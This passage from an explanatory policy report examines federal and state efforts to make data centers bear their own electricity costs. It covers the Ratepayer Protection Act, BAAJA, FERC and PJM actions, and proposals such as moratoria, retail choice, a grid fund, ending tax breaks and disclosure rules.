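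Some of the bill's supporters described it as if it were binding. Brett Guthrie, who chairs the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said it "will ensure that data centers pay their own way," according to the committee's *Ratepayer Protection Act Advances from House Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2026). In her *Ratepayer Protection Act Remarks*, Castor said that under the bill "the data center pays for its own upgrades, not the rest of us." Both statements would be true only in states that chose to adopt the standard. Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican who also backed the bill, acknowledged that many states, including his own, already had tariffs for data centers.

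### Why the bill covers only data centers

The U.S. House of Representatives' original *Ratepayer Protection Act* (2026) applied to any non-residential customer with a peak demand of 100 megawatts or more at one site. Just before the committee vote, the committee's leaders narrowed the definition to facilities that use electricity mainly for data storage and computing. The committee then approved the bill 52–0 on July 21 (Davidson, 2026, *House committee approves data center energy bill*).

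The narrower definition made the bill easier to pass. Groups representing other large electricity users, including the American Iron and Steel Institute, dropped their objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). But technology companies had argued that regulators should treat them like other large customers. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *House Panel Narrows Bill To Protect Ratepayers From Data Center Hikes* includes a warning that the change could anger them and lead to lawsuits.

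The Center for Data Innovation made the technology companies' argument the day after the House vote. It wanted the bill to cover every customer that needs 100 megawatts or more. The main argument for treating data centers differently is that they pose a different kind of risk, as Ohio's commission argued.

Congress could have covered most of that risk without naming data centers by borrowing Virginia's definition, which is based on a customer's size and how steadily it uses power. But that would have put some factories back under the bill, when their trade groups had just stopped opposing it.

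A state that adopted the narrower standard could face the same legal challenge as Ohio, where manufacturers say a tariff for data centers alone is discriminatory. A federal standard might help a state commission justify treating data centers differently, but state law would still apply.

### The fight in the Senate

The House passed the bill 417–3 on September 16, with three Democrats opposed. The next day, Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican who had introduced a similar bill in the Senate, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the top Democrat on the Senate energy committee, objected because the standard would be voluntary. Heinrich asked the Senate to pass his own, mandatory bill instead, but Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, objected (Roll Call, *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate*,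 2026).

On September 30, Republicans tried to bring the House bill up for debate but got only 57 of the 60 votes they needed. Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026) names the four Democrats who voted with them: Maggie Hassan, Amy Klobuchar, Jon Ossoff and Raphael Warnock.

Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, called the bill "toothless" and said his party wanted to make data centers cover their costs "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim." He was right that no state would have had to adopt anything, but the deadlines would have made many commissions hold a proceeding on data center costs, which consumer advocates could have used to argue for stronger rules. Democrats didn't identify any way the bill would have left ratepayers worse off, though they may have feared that passing it would reduce the pressure on Congress to do more.

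John Thune, the Republican leader, called the bill "common sense." He said that, given its support in the House, it was hard to conclude that Democrats had any motive other than denying Republicans a win in an election year. Democrats did have that motive, because Husted was one of the most vulnerable senators and his opponent, Sherrod Brown, was attacking him over data centers.

The House vote is weak evidence that the policy objections were insincere, though, because a bill that requires so little is easy to vote for. Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee, called its data center bills "a good start" but said they didn't go far enough, according to E&E News' *House committee narrows data center energy bill*. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland said the Ratepayer Protection Act was a step in the right direction but left "significant gaps," according to E&E News' *Lawmakers,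 companies tread carefully on data center energy bill*. Heinrich had introduced his mandatory bill over the summer, before Republicans brought theirs to the Senate floor.

Before the vote, Husted told the Senate that his bill was the only way to lower electricity prices that day and that "no other options remain." The same day, Heinrich and three other senators held a news conference at the Capitol to promote BAAJA.

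### What Congress passed after the election

BAAJA is mainly about permits. It shortens federal reviews of power lines, pipelines, solar farms and other energy projects, limits lawsuits against them, and makes it harder for a president to revoke a permit. CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026) calls it the biggest overhaul of the permitting process in decades.

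The Senate passed the bill 62–33 on November 19, with 15 Democrats in favor, and the House passed it 249–176 on December 1. Blum (2026), in *Congress approves milestone legislation to super charge data center growth*, reports that only 46 House Democrats voted for it. Most environmental groups opposed it, and some Democrats wanted to wait until the next Congress, when they would have more seats. Oregon's two senators also sought amendments, including a ban on data centers on public lands, but Republicans blocked votes on them.

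The part of the bill closest to the pledge would require utilities to charge data centers more for transmission service and use the extra money to reduce what other customers pay, as Goggin, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Grid Funding from Data Centers in BAAJA*. They work for the consulting firm Grid Strategies and analyzed the bill before the Senate passed it. They estimate that data centers could pay $55 billion in transmission costs, $35 billion more than they might pay under the old policy.

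Suppose a utility has transmission costs of $1 billion a year and data centers pay $100 million of that. If their payments rose in the same proportion as in the Grid Strategies estimate, they would pay $275 million. Other customers' share would fall from $900 million to $725 million, about 19%. Actual savings would vary a lot among utilities, because some serve many data centers and others serve none.

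This is much stronger than the pledge's promise to pay "adequate network upgrade costs," because it applies to companies that never signed and doesn't let companies decide what is adequate. BAAJA also has a "Ratepayer Protection Floor," a set of further protections that states seem free to adopt or not, as with the House bill.

The transmission charge covers only one of the shared costs that data centers create. It can't stop their demand from raising the capacity price that households pay in PJM. News reports have described the law more broadly. ABC News' *Senate approves bill to speed up permitting reviews* (2026), an AP story, says it would make sure data centers "pay for the energy they use."

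Faster permits might help with that price, because slow permitting is one reason supply has lagged behind demand. But a new plant or line takes years to build even with a permit, so any effect on PJM's auctions will probably be slow. The law could also make it easier to build gas plants for data centers, which is why groups such as Earthjustice fought it. Cheaper transmission may not do much to compensate people who live near those plants.

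In September, Schumer had said that Republicans "really don't want" to make data centers pay, but most Senate Republicans later voted for BAAJA, which was supposed to do so. They may have accepted that part of the bill to get the permitting changes they wanted. Schumer also voted for it, which fits his claim to have wanted something mandatory. But Husted had lost by then, so Thune's suspicion about the timing cannot be ruled out.

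The Senate doesn't appear to have voted again on the Ratepayer Protection Act. If it doesn't pass the bill before this Congress ends in early January, supporters will have to start over in a House with a Democratic majority.

### What the stricter bills would compel

Other bills would go further than the Ratepayer Protection Act. Most would conflict with the current division of authority between the federal government and the states, but that division comes largely from the Federal Power Act, which Congress can change.

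| Bill | What it would compel | Where it meets the limits of federal authority |
|---|---|---|
| Ratepayer Protection Act | State commissions would have to consider making data centers pay for upgrades of all kinds | It avoids a conflict by letting states say no |
| Heinrich's GRID Savings Act | Very large users would have to finance the transmission upgrades they need, under FERC rules | FERC's authority over their connections is in dispute |
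| Schiff's S. 4559 | Large users would have to pay for all the network upgrades that grid studies assign to them | States would still decide retail rates |
| Hawley and Blumenthal's GRID Act | Existing data centers on the grid would have to seek certificates that they don't affect rates | A federal official would have to judge the effects of rates that states set |

Heinrich's bill would let companies fund upgrades in exchange for reliable transmission service, which might appeal to a developer facing a long wait. The Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee's *GRID Savings Act* explains that FERC would have to write clear rules on which upgrades a company needs and what it has to pay for.

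Latitude Media's *One Senate Democrat's answer to Trump's ratepayer protection pledge* points out that the House bill is more aggressive about recovering costs, because Heinrich's bill covers only transmission. The House bill also has a lower size threshold. But FERC could enforce Heinrich's rules, while a state could reject the House standard after considering it. Lawmakers who wanted to cover power plants and local lines had to leave more to the states, because state authority is strongest in those areas.

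Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed a similar approach with fewer benefits for the companies. Under his bill, a large customer would pay 100% of the network upgrades assigned to it, either upfront or through a surcharge over time. The customer couldn't recover the money through credits on later bills, and the utility couldn't charge other transmission customers for the upgrades, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. FERC would also have to create a formal queue for large loads, like the one for new power plants, and data centers would have to show they could reduce demand when the grid needed it, PYMNTS reported.

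Under Schiff's bill, how much a data center company pays would depend on which costs the grid operator's studies assign to it. If a study found that a new data center needed a $50 million line, the company would pay all of it. But if the operator later built a $2 billion regional line because of dozens of data centers, and no study assigned it to any of them, other customers could still pay for most of it. According to the summary, FERC would have to consider the effect on retail customers when it reviewed how operators divided costs, which might reduce this problem.

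The GRID Act, from Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, is the most ambitious of the four. It would guarantee that data centers don't raise consumers' rates, according to Axios' *Senate data-center costs bill ignites debate over consequences* (2026). The lobbying firm Tiber Creek Group, in *Spotlight BYOG* (2026), lists it among bills that would have data centers bring their own generation.

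The U.S. Senate's *GRID Act* (2026) would, for ten years after taking effect, require the owner of an existing data center that draws any power from the grid to request a "Zero Rate Effect Certificate." A cabinet secretary would first study how regulators had divided the cost of connecting and supplying the data center, and how much power it used when demand on the whole grid peaked.

This would supply a test and someone to apply it, both of which the pledge lacks. But the test could be extremely hard to pass in a region short of power, because even one data center has a small effect on PJM's capacity price. Almost every data center in PJM might fail if the secretary took the word "zero" literally, but they might all pass if the secretary ignored small effects, however large their combined effect.

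Hawley was one of two Republican senators to vote against BAAJA. His bill, Schiff's, and Van Hollen's Power for the People Act would all need support from new sponsors in the next Congress. Van Hollen's bill sets more detailed federal rules for dividing costs and also covers noise and land use. Some Democrats would prefer a national moratorium.

### FERC's orders to the grid operators

FERC has been trying to use its existing powers. In June it issued "show cause" orders to six regional grid operators, requiring each to defend its rules for large loads or propose better ones. *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision* (Howland, 2026) quotes Commissioner David LaCerte as saying that FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to fix the problems, "not as a threat, but as a statement of duty."

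FERC has been less willing to let grid operators put pressure on data centers themselves. PJM proposed to cut power during shortages to large loads that hadn't brought matching new generation, which would have given companies a strong reason to keep the pledge's first commitment. In October, FERC rejected most of the plan, saying it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared to be discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), in *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan*.

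PJM tried a different approach in November, when the operators responded to the June orders. It proposed to study requests from large loads and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Other operators concentrated on flexible demand, rules for data centers that bring their own capacity, and clearer information about costs. *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration* (Patel, 2026) describes the proposals as sweeping.

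A joint review could help PJM judge whether enough supply was coming to match new demand. It wouldn't by itself determine who pays, the issue ratepayer advocates from five states had complained about in July. FERC has had the proposals for only a few weeks, and BAAJA has just given it much more work. McCarthy (2026), in *What does BAAJA mean for FERC?*, sees the order in which FERC takes on that work as the main question.

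Even a good federal rule may not fully protect households, because FERC can assign a cost to the right utility, but it usually takes a state tariff to assign it to the right customer. Suppose FERC lets a grid operator charge a utility $20 million a year for a line that serves one data center. The state commission could then require the utility to bill the data center for all of it, or let the utility spread the cost over every customer.

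### A plan to buy new power plants for PJM

To address the shortage itself, the White House and the governors of the PJM states urged PJM in their January statement to give new power plants more certain revenue and to have data centers bring their own generation. An ordinary capacity auction sets the price for only one year, but a plant takes decades to pay off, so investors may find building one too risky even when prices are high.

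PJM responded with the special capacity purchase, which it had planned at 6,800 megawatts. Longer contracts could persuade investors to build, but someone has to pay if the new plants cost more than the market price. If the plants needed, for example, $500 per megawatt-day and the auction price stayed at July's $325, the extra $175 would come to about $434 million a year for 6,800 megawatts. Other customers would benefit from the added supply at no extra cost if data centers paid that amount, but households would help pay for plants built for data centers if PJM spread it over everyone.

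In a rare filing with FERC, the Energy Department argued that PJM should be able to track continuously whether each project opens or is "delayed, reduced, or cancelled," so that it can assign the cost of new plants to the customers responsible for them (quoted in Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*). Without that information, PJM could buy a plant's output for a data center that never opens and then have no obvious customer to charge.

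PJM would also need the states' help. It generally bills utilities and other power suppliers, not individual data centers, so state commissions would have to approve retail rates that passed the cost on to the right companies. The governors promised in January to use their authority to make that happen, but many can't tell their commissions how to rule.

The purchase may now be much smaller, because utilities have cut their forecasts of data center demand. At 630 megawatts, the lowest figure PJM has suggested, the extra cost in the example would be about $40 million a year. Ratepayers would benefit from the smaller purchase if the data centers dropped from the forecasts were never going to open, but if many of them do open, PJM will have bought very little new supply to meet their demand.

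## What do those who want to go further propose?

Some critics think better rates aren't enough. They want to pause construction, let data centers leave the utility system, have technology companies pay to modernize the grid, take away their tax breaks, or force them to publish how much power and water they use. Only pauses have spread widely so far, and most of those are local. A pause across a whole power market could hold down capacity prices a lot, but if one town turns a data center away, it may just move to another town on the same grid.

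### Moratoria

On March 25, 2026, three weeks after the pledge signing, Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill for a national data center moratorium. The Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, would stop companies from building or upgrading any data center that runs AI models "at scale." It would also cover other data centers above 20 megawatts that have liquid cooling or power-dense server racks. Projects already under construction would have to stop too.

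The ban would last until Congress passed laws that met a long list of conditions and expressly ended it. Among other things, the laws would have to keep new data centers from raising consumers' electricity bills, let affected communities reject projects, deny data centers government subsidies, and require federal approval of AI products before their release. Congress could therefore solve the electricity problem and still leave the ban in place because it hadn't agreed on how to protect workers from automation, another of the conditions. This fits the sponsors' aims, which go well beyond electricity bills. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) calls the measure "a reasonable pause to the development of AI."

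Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors, according to her office's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026). WRTV's *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026) described the bill from the start as unlikely to advance in either chamber. Both versions will expire in early January, when this Congress ends.

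Maine came close to passing the first statewide moratorium. Its bill, LD 307, would have banned data centers larger than 20 megawatts until November 2027 (Budion, 2026, *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills' veto*). Governor Janet Mills vetoed it on April 24, saying she supported a pause and would have signed the bill if it had exempted a $550 million data center at a closed paper mill in the town of Jay (Office of Governor Janet Mills, *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*). The mill had accounted for about 22% of the town's tax base, and Mills said the developers would reuse its electrical infrastructure to avoid affecting ratepayers. A size limit treats such a project the same as one that needs new power lines. The legislature failed to override the veto on April 29, with votes of 72–65 in the House and 20–11 to sustain it in the Senate (Kail, *Maine Legislature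 fails to reverse Janet Mills' veto of data center ban*). Maine may try again, since its voters have now elected a governor who campaigned for a pause.

New York acted first. In June its legislature passed a 12-month freeze on data center permits (Dalban, 2026, *New York State Gets One Step Closer to a Data Center Moratorium*). On July 14, Governor Kathy Hochul issued an executive order that paused, for up to a year, new data centers that need more than 50 megawatts (ABC News, 2026, *New York to impose the country's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). By early December a bill with strict regulations was on its way to Hochul, and *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026) reports that many upstate residents want her to sign it. Oregon's governor took a less direct route by asking the state's environmental regulator to pause permits,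 which DCD's *Oregon Governor Tina Kotek asks state environmental regulator to pause permits* describes as a de facto moratorium.

Legislators had introduced moratorium bills in at least 15 states by August, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026). The bills differ widely in the size of project they cover and how long they last. Rockefeller Institute's *Updates on the Cloud* lists one in Virginia that would cover anything above 1 megawatt until every customer waiting for a grid connection had one, or until July 2028. One in South Dakota would cover anything of at least 50 megawatts and end in June 2027.

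Local pauses have multiplied much faster. Sanders's office counted more than 100 in March, and Scripps News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) put the number of local pauses and bans at nearly 500 in October, though the two counts may use different definitions. Greenwood (2026), in *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*, describes several that were in force after the election. Edmond, Oklahoma, extended its pause to June 30, 2027. Boise, Idaho, adopted one on November 10, four days after its mayor proposed it. The Memphis city council tied 6–6 on an 18-month moratorium, then passed a 135-day one.

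A moratorium can hold down bills by keeping new demand off the grid, but it does nothing about data centers that are already running or lines that utilities have already built. New York is unusually well placed to benefit because its grid operator runs a market for that state alone. *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (Data Center Watch, 2026) reports that requests to connect large projects there total more than 12 gigawatts. Virginia shares the PJM regional market with other states, where developers could still build during a Virginia pause. If a developer moved its project from Virginia to Ohio, Virginians might avoid paying for a new line, but the regional capacity price would be about the same.

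So far, the local bans seem to have stopped little construction. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* estimates that the bans have held up 2.3 gigawatts of capacity, compared with the 38 gigawatts that developers expect to open in 2027. That figure probably understates the bans' effect, because it leaves out projects that developers never proposed. But many of the bans are in places with no projects to stop. Boise, for example, had no applications for large data centers when it adopted its pause. Tilton (2026), in *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas*, finds that cities and suburbs have passed most of the bans, while more of the new facilities are going to rural areas.

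Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* objects that halting construction won't stop the demand for computing, and that communities need safeguards for the data centers they do accept. Supporters can answer that a pause gives communities time to write those safeguards. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* says many governments are using pauses this way, some before any developer has arrived. But a pause can end before the rules are finished. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August, and on November 9, after more than three hours of debate, its council sent part of the proposed rules back to the planning commission.

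The same objection applies internationally, since companies could build abroad if the United States stopped construction. Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez anticipated this, and their bill would ban exports of computing hardware for AI data centers to any country without comparable laws. That might slow construction abroad, but it would also turn a dispute about electricity bills and local control into one about trade with most of the world.

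### Letting companies choose their own supplier

Hartman and Chandler of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, want to solve the problem through competition. They argue that state franchise laws, which give utilities their monopolies, are the main barrier to companies building, bringing or buying their own supply. Under their plan, called retail choice, a business could buy electricity from any supplier, and the local utility would still deliver it over its lines.

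The main benefit for other customers would be protection from stranded costs. In the earlier example of a data center that leaves after five years, households had to keep paying for the power plant because the utility had built it. With retail choice, a private supplier would own the plant and take the loss. Hartman and Chandler think large-load tariffs protect households less effectively, because a failed data center could still damage the utility's credit rating and raise its borrowing costs, which customers would then pay through their rates.

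Hartman and Chandler name ten "monopoly states" where businesses want more competition: Indiana, Iowa, Louisiana, Michigan, Missouri, Oklahoma, South Carolina, Virginia, West Virginia and Wisconsin. The label is too strong for at least Virginia, which already lets large customers buy from other suppliers, and Michigan, which allows it for a limited share of a utility's sales. Ohio, Pennsylvania and Texas, by contrast, have let businesses choose their supplier for years.

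Consumer advocates don't seem to have replied to Hartman and Chandler directly. The advocates' usual complaint about retail choice is that suppliers overcharge households, but this proposal is for businesses. A better objection is that a data center that picks its own supplier still adds to demand in the regional market. In PJM, households in states with competitive supply, such as Ohio and New Jersey, have been among the most exposed to rising capacity prices.

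Retail choice could even make scarcity worse if the data center bought the output of an existing plant. The pledge discourages this by calling for new or additive power. Hartman and Chandler think companies gave up too much by agreeing to this, because electricity law normally lets any customer contract with any plant. They expect competition to bring lower-cost supply and consider it one reason Texas is better prepared than other states for growing demand. That may be right where developers can connect new plants quickly. In PJM, where new plants wait years for a connection, a supplier might have no new power to sell even after a company signs a contract.

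A stricter version would take data centers off the grid entirely. The National Taxpayers Union's *Speed to Power* (2026) proposes private electricity systems outside the existing grid. Eliza Martin and Ari Peskoe of Harvard have also suggested that data centers power themselves. According to Heatmap, Peskoe cited a Virginia grid project for which retail customers paid half of the $23 million cost, though only a data center needed it.

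A data center with no grid connection couldn't shift the cost of a power line onto anyone or raise the capacity price, but it could still raise the price of gas and pollute the air nearby. In *As data centers go off-grid, utilities face new cost and planning risks*, Owens and Bazilian (2026) also warn of problems for utilities. For example, a utility would have to decide whether to build for the possibility that a company might want to join the grid later if its turbines proved unreliable.

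### A grid fund paid for by hyperscalers

Jane Flegal of the Searchlight Institute, a policy think tank, sees the data center boom as a chance to pay for a better grid. Grist's *Data centers are straining the grid* (2026) describes her proposal for a fund that would give hyperscalers faster connections in return for payments. The fund would finance grid expansion by utilities and other companies, with priority for clean energy. Consumer and environmental advocates would oversee the spending with policymakers, though Grist doesn't explain who would have the final say. Paying in would be optional, according to Climate Action Now's *Share Searchlight Institute’s report on data centers with your federal representatives*.

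Grist doesn't give a target size for the fund, but it reports that utilities invest about $35 billion a year in transmission, far less than the country needs. Suppose the fund aimed to add a tenth of current investment, or $3.5 billion a year. If all 38 gigawatts of data centers due to open in 2027 contributed, they would owe about $92,000 per megawatt. A 100-megawatt data center would pay $9.2 million once, roughly half its annual minimum demand charges under Virginia's tariff. Many companies would probably pay that to avoid waiting years for power.

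The effect on bills would depend on which lines the fund paid for. If it paid for lines that utilities would have built anyway, and regulators didn't let utilities earn a return on them, customers would avoid about $315 million a year for each $3.5 billion spent, at the financing costs used earlier. If it paid for extra lines, customers would save only to the extent that those lines gave them access to cheaper power.

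Selling faster connections could also backfire. A data center that connects two years early adds two years of demand. In a region short of power plants, the resulting rise in capacity prices could cost customers more than the fund saves them. A factory that couldn't afford the fee might also have to wait longer. The fund could limit the price increase by spending on new supply as well as power lines, and by offering early connections only where the grid has spare capacity.

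Flegal responds to skeptics that companies are already paying for infrastructure, but through separate deals with utilities. She told Grist that the companies risk "building a secondary grid behind the existing grid that benefits only them." The fund would at least direct some of that money to lines that everyone can use. Groundwork Collaborative, a progressive group, would rather have the government lead. It proposes a National Power Authority and a Grid Trust Fund to plan and finance long-distance lines, along with targeted rate freezes for households. Public financing wouldn't depend on hyperscalers choosing to contribute, but taxpayers could lose money if the expected demand never came.

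### Ending tax exemptions

Many states let data centers buy servers without paying sales tax. Virginia's exemption cost the state $1.6 billion in a year, and Georgia's will cost $2.5 billion this fiscal year, according to Ruddock. Common Dreams cites a 2025 CNBC investigation that found 37 states had laws specifically exempting data centers. Ruddock and the groups she quotes, including Georgia Conservation Voters, argue that companies able to spend so much on computing don't need the tax breaks.

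In March, Virginia lawmakers were considering a budget that would end the state's tax exemption for data centers. Mills vetoed Maine's moratorium on construction, but on the same day she signed LD 713, which bars data centers from the state's business tax incentive programs. Hochul plans to reconsider tax incentives in New York, and Pennsylvania's governor wants to attach conditions to his state's exemption. In April, Port Washington, Wisconsin, where OpenAI and Oracle are building a data center, became the first American city to require voter approval for future data center tax incentives above $10 million, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*

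Ending an exemption helps taxpayers much more directly than ratepayers. The money would go to the state treasury, and the utility's costs and the market price of power would stay the same. A legislature could still spend the money on bills. Virginia has about 3.4 million households, so $1.6 billion would give each a credit of about $39 a month. The state's legislative auditors warned that data center growth could raise a typical Dominion bill by $14 to $37 a month by 2040, so the credit would be slightly more than the top of that range.

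The actual revenue would be lower if companies moved to a state that kept its exemption. Virginia wouldn't lose sales tax on servers, which it doesn't collect now, but counties like Loudoun would lose property taxes. How many companies would leave is uncertain. They need power quickly, and many have accepted strict electricity tariffs to get it, so the tax might not drive them away. But $1.6 billion a year is a strong reason to at least compare states. Neighboring states could avoid bidding against each other by ending their exemptions together, though none could be sure the others would follow through.

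### Mandatory disclosure

Senators Josh Hawley and Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, have asked for federal reporting on data centers' energy use. The moratorium bill would go much further by requiring the Energy Department to publish a quarterly report on each AI data center's power and water use, emissions, noise, jobs and agreements with utilities. The department could use subpoenas and inspections to check the figures. Some states have started with water. In September, Texas moved to penalize data centers that don't report their water use, according to Urbano (2026), in *Data Centers*.

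Publishing a data center's power use wouldn't lower anyone's bill, but most of the other proposals would work badly without it. The moratorium bill would require regulators to tell whether a data center has raised other customers' bills, which they can't do without knowing how much power it used at peak times. The managers of a grid fund would need to know where demand was growing before deciding where to build. A state that gave tax breaks only to companies that brought new supply would have to compare that supply with what their data centers consumed.

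Disclosure could also improve the forecasts that raise capacity prices. AEP Ohio's regulators found that the utility had counted some data centers more than once. If every developer had to list its planned sites in one national registry, a grid operator could see when a company had asked three utilities for power but intended to build only one data center. Developers would have to report on projects before they opened, not just on electricity they had already used.

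Companies would probably object that the figures are trade secrets. A detailed record of a data center's demand might help a competitor estimate how many chips it has or when it trains a new model. That justifies withholding hourly figures from the public, but not annual totals. Regulators could see the detailed data in confidence, and the public could see the totals after a delay. Towns would still need some of the information early. Nondisclosure agreements can keep a project's details secret until officials have finished negotiating, and a report published two years later comes too late to help residents decide whether to accept the project.

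### How the five compare

| Proposal | Legal force | Speed | Who bears the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium | Binding while it lasts | Days for a city, longer for a state | Developers with stalled projects, and towns that wanted the tax revenue |
| Retail choice | Needs a state law where a utility has a monopoly | Years, because suppliers would have to build plants | Suppliers and data centers, except for the cost of shared lines |
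| Grid fund | Needs an institution to run it, and companies could decline to pay | Years, because lines take a long time to build | Contributors, unless the fund borrows or utilities share the cost |
| Ending tax exemptions | Binding on companies that buy equipment in the state | As soon as the next budget | States that lose projects, while ratepayers keep the risks they have now |
| Disclosure | Binding if regulators can punish companies that don't report | Months for the first reports | Nobody new, but outsiders can see who already bears it |

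A legislature could adopt several of these proposals together. Retail choice and a moratorium are hard to combine, since retail choice is meant to speed up private investment and a moratorium stops it, but most of the others are compatible. A state could pause large projects for a year, collect data on the ones already running, and use the results to decide what new ones should pay and whether they deserve a tax break.

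New York is closest to trying this. Hochul's package combines the pause with a study of data centers' effects on the grid, a plan to make developers contribute to grid upgrades, and the review of tax incentives. Her order expires by July 2027. If the state hasn't finished its rules by then, it will have to extend the pause or let more than 12 gigawatts of projects go ahead without them.
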